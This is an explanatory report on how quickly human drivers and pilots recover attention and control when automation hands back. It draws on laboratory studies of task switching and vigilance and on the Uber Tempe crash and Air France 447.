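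Drivers also have to interpret that information, which could itself take up attention. Beers, Bowers and colleagues examined this problem in *Applications of Multiple Spatial Audio Cues to Rotorcraft Scenarios*. Military-qualified helicopter pilots in a simulator heard several directional sounds at once while they flew in formation and searched for objects. Speech is easier to understand than a code of tones, but it is slow. Saying "lorry closing on your left" takes well over a second, and in that time a car on a motorway travels more than 30 metres.

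## Why does recovery take so much longer than a switch of attention?

An alert can bring a driver's eyes back to the road in about half a second, and the central bottleneck usually delays a response by less than a second. Yet drivers seem to need 7 to 40 seconds to understand the traffic and steer steadily. Four other processes could explain the extra time. The driver may still be thinking about the previous task, and may have to remember what they were doing before it. They also have to watch the traffic long enough to see how it is moving, and they may have to relearn how the car responds to their steering.

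### Leaving the old task

Changing tasks slows people down even when the tasks don't overlap. In 1995, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell had people alternate between two easy tasks, classifying letters and classifying digits, in a fixed order, so that everyone knew when a change was coming. They were still slower on the first response after a change than when they repeated a task. Psychologists call this difference the switch cost. Preparing for the change reduces it, but in other experiments some of the delay remained even when people had as much as ten seconds to prepare.

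The usual interpretation is that people can't get completely ready for a task without doing it. The previous task matters too, according to *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching*. People who had completed that task were slower after a switch however long they had to prepare, while people who had only seen the cue to get ready for it were slower only when the preparation time was short. Doing a task therefore seems to have a lingering effect that merely getting ready for it does not.

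Switch costs are far too small to explain a recovery of many seconds. Turrill, Coleman and colleagues (2016) report in *The Residual Costs of Multitasking* that Rogers and Monsell found switch costs of 50 to 300 milliseconds, and that performance in such experiments is almost back to normal by the second response.

Measurements in real cars suggest a much longer effect. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring Cognitive Distraction in the Automobile III* (2015) put the impairment after a voice command at up to 27 seconds. *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) describes the experiment behind this figure. The 257 participants drove one of ten new car models around a 2.7-mile loop in a residential part of Salt Lake City with a 25 mph speed limit. At set points, they used voice commands to call a contact, dial a number or tune the radio.

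Throughout the drive, a red light at the edge of the driver's vision flashed every three to five seconds, and the driver pressed a switch attached to their thumb when they saw it. A slow press suggests the driver has little attention to spare. The researchers grouped the presses into three-second intervals after the end of each voice command and compared them with presses on a lap without commands.

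In the ninth interval, which ended at 27 seconds, drivers still reacted reliably more slowly than on that lap. But the curve that Strayer and colleagues fitted to the averages falls steeply at first, from a reaction time of about 806 milliseconds in the first three seconds to 595 in the fifth interval (12 to 15 seconds) and 533 in the ninth. More than three quarters of that improvement had come by 15 seconds. By then, drivers' workload was about the same as the researchers had previously measured in people talking on a phone.

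Twenty-seven seconds is thus the last point at which the researchers in this study could distinguish the effect from chance. That point depends partly on how many people take part, because a larger study can detect a smaller difference. Turrill and colleagues used the same method with 65 drivers, who gave commands to phone assistants such as Siri, and found a reliable difference for only 18 seconds. The type of system may also matter. Work Truck, a trade magazine, gives 27 seconds for the worst systems and more than 15 for the least distracting.

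The effect is also small for most of its duration. Between commands, drivers in Turrill and colleagues' study reacted an average of 68 milliseconds later than when they were only driving. A car at 30 metres per second travels about two metres in that time.

Later experiments found that the effect can last longer than 27 seconds. In *The Persistence of Distraction* (2022), Strayer's group had people count backwards at intervals while doing another task. Scientific American's *Distracted Driving Is More Dangerous Than People Realize, New Research Shows* describes the experiments. In the first, 32 people used a steering wheel to keep a triangle over a moving dot and pressed a button whenever a device on their collarbone vibrated. They counted for 20 seconds, then stopped for 30. At the end of those 30 seconds, they still responded to the vibrations more slowly than before they had started counting.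 In the second, 47 people drove in a simulator and performed worse throughout a 45-second recovery period.

Turrill and colleagues suggest that either the old task lingers in the driver's mind or the driver has to regain awareness of the surroundings. People in the dot experiment had no traffic to catch up with, so lost awareness can't be the whole explanation. Strayer's group suggests that people load a new task into working memory quickly but take much longer to clear it out.

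Expecting more counting may also have taken up some of people's attention. This could keep their reactions slower than normal for a long time, but it would not explain why the effect was largest at first and then faded.

There is fairly good evidence that a task can keep distracting people for 15 seconds or more after they stop doing it. This evidence is weaker for takeovers, because the people in these studies had never stopped steering. Counting also didn't make them worse at following the dot, even while they were counting. Lingering distraction might make a driver slower to notice a pedestrian, but it probably doesn't explain 40 seconds of unsteady steering.

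### Finding one's place again

People who return to an interrupted task have to work out what to do next, and the time between their return and their first step is called the resumption lag. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, explain the lag by treating a goal, such as "pull out after this lorry", as an ordinary memory. A goal becomes more active when a person thinks of it and fades when they don't, and the most active goal directs what they do.

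This has three consequences. Old goals interfere with the current one, so a person may start redoing something they had already finished. A new goal takes a moment to become strong enough to override the old ones. And a person can retrieve a suspended goal only with a cue that was present both when they left the task and when they came back.

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, give a simple formula for how active a goal is:

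activation = ln(n / √T)

Here n is the number of times the person has retrieved the goal and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. Someone who has thought of a goal ten times in four seconds has an activation of ln(10/2), or 1.61. After a 12-second interruption in which they don't think of it, T is 16 and the activation is 0.92. After 20 more seconds, it is 0.51. The goal fades more in the first 12 seconds than in the next 20, so the resumption lag should grow with the length of the interruption, but more and more slowly.

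Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, found this pattern. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the screen switched to a task in which they chased an aeroplane symbol with the mouse. The interruptions lasted from 3 to 58 seconds. A logarithmic curve fitted the average lags of 11 students closely:

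resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189.4 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

This gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption and 1.80 seconds after a 58-second one. The students also chose the wrong next step in about 2% of cases after the shortest interruptions and 10% after the longest. In another experiment, with interruptions of up to 13 seconds, the lag averaged 1.32 seconds after a blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane task and 1.79 after a task that involved remembering letters. People presumably had less chance to keep the recorder in mind during the harder tasks.

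Monk and colleagues tested interruptions of no more than a minute, but even if the curve continued to ten minutes, the lag would be only 2.2 seconds. Part of any lag is the time a person needs to make the next click. In the first experiment, people who had not been interrupted took 0.95 seconds between clicks, so the interruption itself added about 0.6 seconds.

People can still be slow after they take the first step. In an experiment with a tank-battle game and more than 13,000 interruptions, people were slow for about ten responses after an interruption, over some 15 seconds, and lost four to five seconds in total. One explanation is that each thing they remembered about the game reminded them of the next. Of the laboratory findings on interruptions, this is the closest to the gradual recovery seen in drivers.

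The game stayed as the players had left it, but traffic keeps moving. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people interrupted while solving a puzzle had more trouble resuming if the visual cues had changed in the meantime. For drivers who have been reading, nearly all the cues have changed, and most of their old goals are out of date. They may still have to remember which exit they need, but that should take a second or two at most. So although the resumption lag is well established, it probably explains little of the delay after a takeover.

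### What took 23 minutes

Gloria Mark, who studies digital distraction at UC Irvine, is often credited with finding that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption, but she measured something else. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, for example, says she found that it takes over 23 minutes to regain focus fully, which would be much longer than a driver's 40 seconds.

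For *No Task Left Behind*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) observed 24 information workers in detail during their ordinary working days. In slides published by UC Irvine (2008), Mark reported that people resumed 81.9% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds. The average excludes work that they didn't resume that day.

The 23 minutes are the time people spent away from the task. Mark told Gallup in an interview that they usually did about two other tasks before going back to the first. If someone leaves a report at 10:00 to take a phone call, answers some emails, returns to the report at 10:23 and starts typing two seconds later, Mark's measure is 23 minutes and the resumption lag is two seconds.

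According to the slides, people also caused 44% of the interruptions themselves, for example by leaving their cubicle or checking email. Mark said that the intervening tasks make it harder for people to reorient themselves, but the 23-minute figure doesn't measure how much harder, and it can't be used to estimate how soon a driver can recover.

### Building a picture of the traffic

Even with a clear mind, the driver has to look at the road to find out what is on it. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, propose an equation for how awareness grows from the moment the driver starts looking:

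S(t) = A × r × (1 − e^(−B × r × t)), where r = E_max / E_required

S is the level of awareness after t seconds, and A and B are constants estimated from data. E_max is the most visual effort the driver can make, and E_required is the effort needed to take in everything relevant. Awareness rises quickly at first and then levels off. A busier road requires more effort, which makes r smaller, so the driver learns about the traffic more slowly and ends up knowing less about it.

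Lu and colleagues checked this curve's shape against the earlier video-clip experiment, using the error in how many cars people placed when they rebuilt the scenes. The table gives the errors from the fitted curves.

| Time spent looking | Error with 4 cars | Error with 6 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| 3 s | 4.0% | 12.7% |
| 7 s | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| 12 s | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| 20 s | 1.8% | 7.2% |

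The part of the error that people could eliminate by looking halved every 0.8 seconds with four cars and every 2.1 seconds with six. Even after 20 seconds, people miscounted more with six cars than with four.

The good fit supports the equation only modestly. Each curve has three adjustable numbers and only six clip lengths to match, so many other curves that level off would fit about as well. The equation also implies that r should change the speed of learning and the final level of awareness in the same proportion. In the fitted curves, the rate with six cars is 40% of the rate with four, but the total improvement is 56% of that with four, so A and B would have to differ between the two scenes. Lu and colleagues allow for this and suggest collecting data for each type of traffic. Until someone does, the equation can't predict how long a driver will need on a new stretch of road.

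### Waiting to see a car get closer

Drivers take longer to judge other cars' speeds than to count the cars, partly because they can't see a slow change in distance until it is large enough. Suppose a driver looks up and sees a car 60 metres ahead, and is gaining on it at 1.25 metres per second, the smaller of the speed differences in the video clips. If the driver notices the change once the distance has shrunk by 12%, the gap has to shrink by 7.2 metres, which takes about 5.8 seconds.

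During those 5.8 seconds, the image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows from 1.72 to 1.95 degrees of the driver's field of view. Even a fully alert driver could fail to notice any change for the first few seconds.

The 12% is an assumption, and the time a driver needs to notice the change is proportional to it. A driver who could notice a 5% change would need 2.4 seconds, and one who needed a 20% change would take 9.6 seconds. The speed difference matters just as much. If the driver were gaining at 20 km/h, the 12% change would take only 1.3 seconds.

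Watching several cars adds to the delay but does not multiply it by the number of cars, because each car's distance keeps changing while the driver looks elsewhere. Suppose six cars are all 60 metres away, their distances are changing at the same rate, and a driver looks at each in turn for half a second. The driver first looks at the sixth car after 2.5 seconds, and again after 5.5 and 8.5 seconds. By the second look, its distance has changed by only about 6%, which is too little to notice. By the third, it has changed by 12.5%, so the driver needs 8.5 seconds to notice that all six are moving relative to their own car. This assumes the driver remembers each car's distance exactly, so a real driver would probably need longer.

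This delay is less dangerous than it sounds, because the cars whose movement is hardest to see are usually those that leave the most time to respond. The driver in the first example would take 48 seconds to reach the car ahead, and the 5.8-second delay is 12% of that. At any constant closing speed, if people notice a 12% change, they notice it when 12% of the time to a collision has passed. A driver three seconds from hitting a stationary car therefore needs only about 0.4 seconds to see it getting closer.

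Slow changes can explain why people in the video-clip experiment were still getting better at judging speeds after 12 seconds, but that doesn't mean a driver is helpless for that long. This cause is the most certain of the four because it follows from geometry and the limits of eyesight, but the size of its effect depends on the traffic.

### Getting used to the steering again

A driver who understands the scene can still turn the wheel too far, because the car may no longer respond the way they learned to expect. If the steering ratio is 15 to 1, turning the steering wheel by 30 degrees turns the front wheels by 2 degrees. At 10 to 1, the same movement turns them by 3 degrees, so a driver who expected 15 to 1 will overshoot.

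Few cars change their steering ratio that much, but speed also affects how a car responds to steering. For a given angle of the wheel, the sideways acceleration rises roughly with the square of the speed. A driver who last steered at 50 mph and takes over at 70 will feel nearly twice the sideways force from the same movement.

In *Motor learning affects car-to-driver handover in automated vehicles* (Russell, Harbott and colleagues, 2016), drivers practised a lane change in a real car on a test track, let the car drive itself and then took over again. If the steering's response had changed since they last held the wheel, they steered differently at first and had to adjust. They knew about the change, but knowing that the steering is more sensitive is evidently not enough to move the hands correctly.

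The experiment is good evidence that this adjustment happens, but it doesn't show that the adjustment takes tens of seconds on an ordinary motorway, where the car usually feels much as it did before. The adjustment might partly explain why Pampel and colleagues' drivers were unsteady at first. It wouldn't explain why they held their lane better after playing a game, since they had to get used to the wheel again either way.

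### What better alerts and practice could shorten

A louder or clearer alert can save little time if the driver already looks up within half a second. An earlier alert could help more, because the driver could put the old task aside before having to steer. Even then, Strayer's results suggest that some distraction would remain for about 15 seconds after the driver stopped the old task.

Warnings can also shorten the resumption lag. Trafton and colleagues interrupted 17 people playing the tank game. The eight who had eight seconds' warning before each interruption resumed the game faster than the nine who had none. But this warning came before people left the task they would return to. For a driver, the equivalent moment is when the car takes over, which is too early to memorise anything useful about the traffic at the handback.

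The people without a warning resumed faster as they got more practice during the experiment. Practice also helped Strayer and colleagues' drivers. After five days with the car, they reacted 9% faster during voice commands and 3.5% faster when only driving, but the systems that had been difficult on the first day were still relatively difficult. Drivers could probably also learn to put a phone down promptly and check the mirrors in a sensible order, and practice at different speeds might help them adjust their steering sooner.

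Neither practice nor a simple alert can make a slow change in distance visible sooner. A car could measure the closing speed with radar and display it, so the driver wouldn't have to judge it by eye. But the driver would still have to read the display, match it to the right car and trust it.

The four processes also overlap, so removing one may save less time than expected. Suppose the old task distracts a driver for ten seconds, and the driver needs 8.5 seconds to see how six cars are moving. If the distraction doesn't slow this down, eliminating it would shorten full recovery by only 1.5 seconds.

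## Can a person keep watch instead of waiting for an alert?

People have done badly at keeping constant watch in experiments since the 1940s. Yet Level 2 systems depend on drivers watching the road, and doing so would help if drivers otherwise need many seconds to work out what the traffic is doing. When the British government consulted on rules for self-driving cars, many respondents wanted the person in the driving seat to watch the road in those cars too, according to the Department for Transport. The Law Commissions decided against requiring this because self-driving would then have little appeal.

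### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, reports that the observers missed more signals as a watch went on, although they were well trained and had good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, the aim was to find the best length for a shift.

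In two-hour sessions, Mackworth had people watch a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank dial in small jumps, about one per second. Roughly a dozen times every half hour, the pointer made a double jump, which was easy to see, and the person had to press a button. In the results he published in 1948, people became noticeably worse at detecting the double jumps after about 30 minutes, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The radar operators themselves lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency in the same time, and the air force cut their shifts sharply.

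People's detection rate can fall even if they see as well as before. Someone who has waited ten minutes for a double jump may want to be surer before pressing the button, which is a change in bias. Or their mind may be elsewhere when the jump comes, which is a lapse. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a new paper in which McCarley and colleagues found changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in people's ability to tell a signal from a non-signal. If this holds for driving, making a hazard more conspicuous would do little to help a driver whose attention has lapsed.

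### Exhaustion or a drifting mind?

The most widely held explanation for why people get worse at watching over time, according to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, is that watching uses up a limited pool of attention faster than people can refill it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* supports this with experiments in which harder tasks produced a larger decline, and lack of sleep seemed to make it worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* adds that performance fell significantly when tasks loaded both spatial and verbal memory rather than only one.

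The rival explanation, described in *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, is that people have as much attention as before but direct more and more of it to thoughts unrelated to the task. Lupiáñez and his co-editors summarise two recent studies that favour this view. Schwartzman and colleagues found that unrelated thoughts became more frequent as performance declined, even over short periods. In their study and one by Drody and colleagues, motivation and interest reduced both the unrelated thoughts and the decline in performance.

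If the exhaustion theory is right and keeping watch drains a limited supply of attention, finding the task interesting should not restore it. Its defenders could reply that motivated people draw on reserves that others leave unused, but they would then need a way to measure what is left. The drifting-mind theory has trouble explaining lapses on harder tasks, since the mind should wander most during easy ones.

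A third theory combines the two, holding that the total amount of attention stays constant but people gradually lose control over where it goes. One study found that control and vigilance declined together, as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that the loss of control caused the decline in vigilance. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that, after more than 75 years of research, no single theory accounts for the decline in vigilance.

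The theories suggest shorter watches for people who are exhausted and a more engaging task for those whose minds drift. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) report in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* that regular performance feedback lessens the decline, by an amount that depends on the person's cognitive ability. Feedback would be harder to arrange in a car, because good automation may run for weeks without a failure for the driver to detect.

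### Is watching a road like watching a clock?

The clock's figures can't simply be applied to driving, because a road is more interesting than a blank dial and its hazards last longer. A double jump is over in a second, but a stationary lorry stays in view and looks larger as the car approaches, so a driver whose attention lapses for two seconds may still see it in time. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* also notes that the demands of a task affect how soon the decrement starts and how large it becomes. However, researchers have found a decrement in work that resembles real jobs, including detecting computer intrusions, operating partly automated trains and controlling industrial processes.

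The evidence from driving is mixed. In one simulator experiment, 25 minutes of monotonous monitoring could tire drivers but did not make them worse at taking over. In another, most people reported being very drowsy within 15 minutes. They then steered less steadily when they took over, but most other measures of their driving did not get worse. On American interstates, drivers who used Level 2 automation more than 70% of the time showed no significant increase in fatigue or fidgeting compared with a control condition.

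These results suggest that sleepy drivers can still take over reasonably well when they get a takeover request. The results are less reassuring about failures that come without a warning, because the driver then has to notice the problem unaided, which is what Mackworth's volunteers found hard.

### Why reliable automation is harder to watch

Molloy and Parasuraman pointed out in 1996 that automation creates this kind of watching, because somebody has to look out for the failures of an imperfect system. Those failures become rarer as the system improves. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of how such monitoring affects people. After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability.

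This happened only when people had other work to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) likewise found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Complacency here means paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it seldom fails.

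People have good reason to spend less time checking something that nearly always works. Suppose a car needs its driver's help without warning once in 100 hours, and the driver looks at a phone a third of the time. If the glances are unrelated to the traffic, the car will need help during a glance about once in 300 hours. Someone who drives an hour a day would then go about ten months without a glance having any consequences, so nothing in the driver's own experience would discourage the habit.

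### Drowsy supervisors

Taking the phone away might restore the good performance that Parasuraman and his co-authors saw when people had nothing else to do, but it might also put the driver to sleep. In *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*, Miller, Sun and colleagues (2015) put 48 students in a simulator on a deliberately dull road. The car drove itself for three eight-and-a-half-minute stretches. Each student spent one supervising the car, one watching an animated film and one reading a novel on a tablet, in varying order. The researchers counted students as drowsy if they yawned at least twice or closed their eyes for more than five seconds at a time.

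In the last stretch of the drive, 13 of the 16 students who were supervising showed signs of drowsiness (81%), compared with 3 of the 32 who were watching or reading (9%). In the first stretch, only three of the 16 supervisors had shown such signs. The researchers report the rates for the last stretch as 27% and 6%, but those are percentages of all 48 students, not of each group. Their test statistic for that stretch also fits groups of 16.

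The drowsy supervisors did not drive worse, though. In the last stretch, they pressed the button to take control after an average of 3.74 seconds, about a second sooner than the readers and film watchers. Shortly after the handback, another car cut in or a pedestrian stepped out, and the groups did not differ significantly in how soon they reacted or how close they came to a collision. Everyone had five seconds to prepare, which may have been enough to hide any difference. The students were also 18 to 24 years old and had supervised for less than nine minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the second hour of a motorway journey.

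Whether a driver who is busy with another activity does better than a bored one seems to depend on the activity. The Department for Transport cites an experiment by Jiang, Wang and Tang (2024) in which people who had been playing games took over faster than people who had been monitoring. It also cites one by Marti and colleagues (2022) in which drivers deeply absorbed in reading aloud had more collisions after an unplanned takeover than undistracted drivers.

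### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to watch the road and step in if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the drive from video and the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

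The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman began to cross the road ahead, pushing a bicycle. The operator's phone was streaming a television show. A camera facing the operator showed that, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the previous lap of the same section of road. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She last looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

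The alert sounded about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. The system had detected an object 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and other. It discarded the object's previous positions with each change, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but it was designed to then delay braking for a second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take control.

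The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Uber trained its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. Someone already watching the road would therefore probably have had enough time, but the margin is tight for someone who first has to look up.

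The same operator had responded normally to an alert about 19 minutes before the crash, taking control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. She noted the event on a tablet and handed control back ten seconds later. The system did not alert her again until it was too late to prevent the crash.

The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Supervisors rarely looked at the video from the inward-facing cameras, yet they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings, although she had completed the route 73 times with the automation on. Catching 18 operators through infrequent checks suggests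 that she was not the only one, though one crash can't show how common her behaviour was.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the car. The NTSB regarded the second operator as a backup for spotting hazards and a reminder to the first of their duties. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements. Uber later restored the second operator and the emergency braking, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

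### Partial automation on public roads

People who use Level 2 automation in their own cars have no employer checking on them. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports that drivers can start doing more distracting things once the novelty of such a system wears off. In the interstate study, the car issued more warnings as drivers used the automation for longer, even though they were selective about when to use it and preferred to drive by hand in demanding conditions. Experiments with first-time users may therefore make supervision look easier than it is after a year of use.

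Regulators have focused on what the car does when the driver may not be paying attention. The NTSB attributed a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, partly to inattention and overreliance on the automation. It asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert them when they are not. Steering wheel sensors can detect a hand, and cameras can track where the driver is looking.

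The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) since 2024. In *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, Condon (2026) reports that the agency escalated the investigation this year, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. The investigation concerns crashes in which the system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. Tesla requires drivers to watch the road at all times, so they should not have needed an alert. The agency is investigating anyway, which suggests that it does not regard the driver's duty to watch as enough.

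In 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology. Neither investigation measures how often drivers look away, and crash reports can be wrong about whether the driver or the software was in control. Condon describes a crash in Katy, Texas, that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

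### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

A camera that checks a driver's gaze would have detected the glances in Tempe. But it can't detect whether a driver looking ahead is thinking about the traffic, and people can overlook even a gorilla in the middle of a scene they are watching. A driver may also see a stopped lorry and do nothing, expecting the car to brake by itself because it always has before. A reminder to look at the road would not correct that expectation.

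Researchers are looking for more direct signs of a wandering mind. According to Lupiáñez and his co-editors, Zheng and colleagues found patterns in brain activity that distinguish mind wandering from attention to a task, and Shelat and colleagues predicted lapses from the timing of people's responses. Few drivers would wear the electrodes needed for the first method, and the second needs a steady supply of responses. Drivers provide these through small steering corrections when they steer by hand, but not when they only watch.

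Another option is to swap the roles, so that the person drives and the automation monitors. Researchers tested this in a simulator with 91 people, who all did a visual memory task during the drive. Some supervised the automation, some drove by hand with a backup that took control when a monitoring system detected that they needed it, and some drove with no automation. The supervisors were more distracted and failed to respond to more hazards than either of the other groups, although keeping a hand on the wheel helped them respond. One version of the backup tracked the driving situation as well as the driver's eyes, and it made fewer unnecessary takeovers with no loss of safety.

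## What happens when automation hands back in aircraft and control rooms?

Accident records suggest that airline pilots and reactor operators, who train for emergencies and rarely work alone, usually manage a handback better than a driver who has been reading a magazine. When they do fail, it is seldom because they responded too slowly, and some of the worst failures began with a fast response.

### Air France 447

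On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

The pilots lost control in a stall. In a stall, the angle at which the wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep, and the wings lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall, but without reliable airspeeds they switched to a mode that lacks this protection. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

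| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying says he has the controls, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up |
| 5 s | The stall warning sounds for about a second, and again briefly at 8 s |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds; the pilot flying sets full thrust and pulls the nose up |
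| About 61 s | All three speed displays agree |
| 97 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 252 s | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 263 s | The recording ends |

The pilot flying had the controls almost at once, which is an excellent takeover by the measure researchers use for drivers, but it was also the start of the accident. The BEA's simulation showed that if he had done nothing, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left with little change in pitch or altitude. Instead it climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, losing speed as it gained height in air too thin to sustain the climb. It was at about 37,500 feet when the long stall warning began.

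### Were the pilots out of the loop?

About two minutes before the disconnection, the copilots had turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid bad weather, and then slowed down for turbulence. They had not been doing anything like reading or playing Tetris, and the voice recording contains no sign of drowsiness. In the terms that Merat and colleagues use for drivers, they were on the loop, monitoring the aircraft without controlling it.

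There were gaps in what the pilots knew, however. Neither had mentioned that ice crystals might disable the speed readings, and both may have underestimated how close the aircraft was to a stall at that height. But they were already largely attentive to the flight when the autopilot disconnected. The more serious loss of awareness came afterwards, while they were concentrating on the instruments.

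Drivers in the video-clip experiments understood more the longer they looked, but the copilots did not, partly because their displays were wrong or hard to interpret. The left-hand speed display was incorrect for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 seconds and the right-hand display for up to 61 seconds. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the crew got no message about it. The fault screen showed only the consequences, one after another. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the pilots to worry about flying too fast.

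The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's steering, also disappeared and came back several times. Just before the long stall warning, it returned in a mode that indicated a climb. The BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed the bars.

Once the stall was deep, the stall warning could mislead a pilot into thinking that pulling the nose up was working. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

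An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. They may not have registered it, as happened to some of the pilots in Dehais and colleagues' windshear experiment, or they may have heard it and dismissed it.

### Surprise and lack of practice

The BEA attributes the excessive first inputs largely to startle, made worse by the pilot's lack of practice at high altitude. It finds his continued nose-up inputs harder to explain. He may have been absorbed in controlling the roll, or may have half-consciously carried out the climb he had hoped to make before the disconnection.

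Surprise can't be the whole explanation, because other crews recovered. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Yet there is no sign that any of these crews carried out the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and some did not identify the problem at all. They kept control mostly by holding a normal cruising attitude or descending a little.

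This comparison suggests that pilots can survive a poor understanding of the situation if they don't disturb a stable aircraft. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the investigators could study only flights with adequate records. In 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled up sharply when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go. They then pushed the nose down hard whenever the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its altitude. The Air France crew also reacted violently at first, but the TAM pilots believed the warning.

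The Air France copilots had little experience to help them do the same. They had practised stalls in a simulator at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Neither had trained at high altitude to fly the aircraft by hand or to handle unreliable airspeed.

Ordinary flights gave them little practice either. In the previous three months, the pilot flying had logged 191 hours but only eight take-offs and seven landings. If we assume, for illustration, that he flew by hand for five minutes around each of these, he had an hour and a quarter of manual flying, or less than 1% of the time. Bainbridge's warning that skills decay without use applies only in part, because nobody had taught him this particular skill.

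Misleading information and missing training explain more of the accident than a slow return of attention does. All three speed displays agreed after about a minute, but the crew did not recognise the stall in the more than three minutes that remained. A longer handback might have reduced the crew's surprise, but they would still not have understood the alarm or known how to fly by hand at 35,000 feet.

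In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding some imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). An appeals court overturned this in May 2026, 17 years after the crash, and convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Airways reports that the court pointed to the known risk of icing and inadequate pilot training. Airbus said it would appeal, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The verdict does not measure how much each cause contributed, but both problems existed before the pilots took over the controls.

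### Surprise in the simulator

In a simulator, researchers can compare how the same pilots handle an emergency with and without surprise, which they can't do with an accident. In one experiment, 18 active Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies such as a stall, first as they knew them from training and then in less familiar circumstances. They responded well to the familiar versions. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

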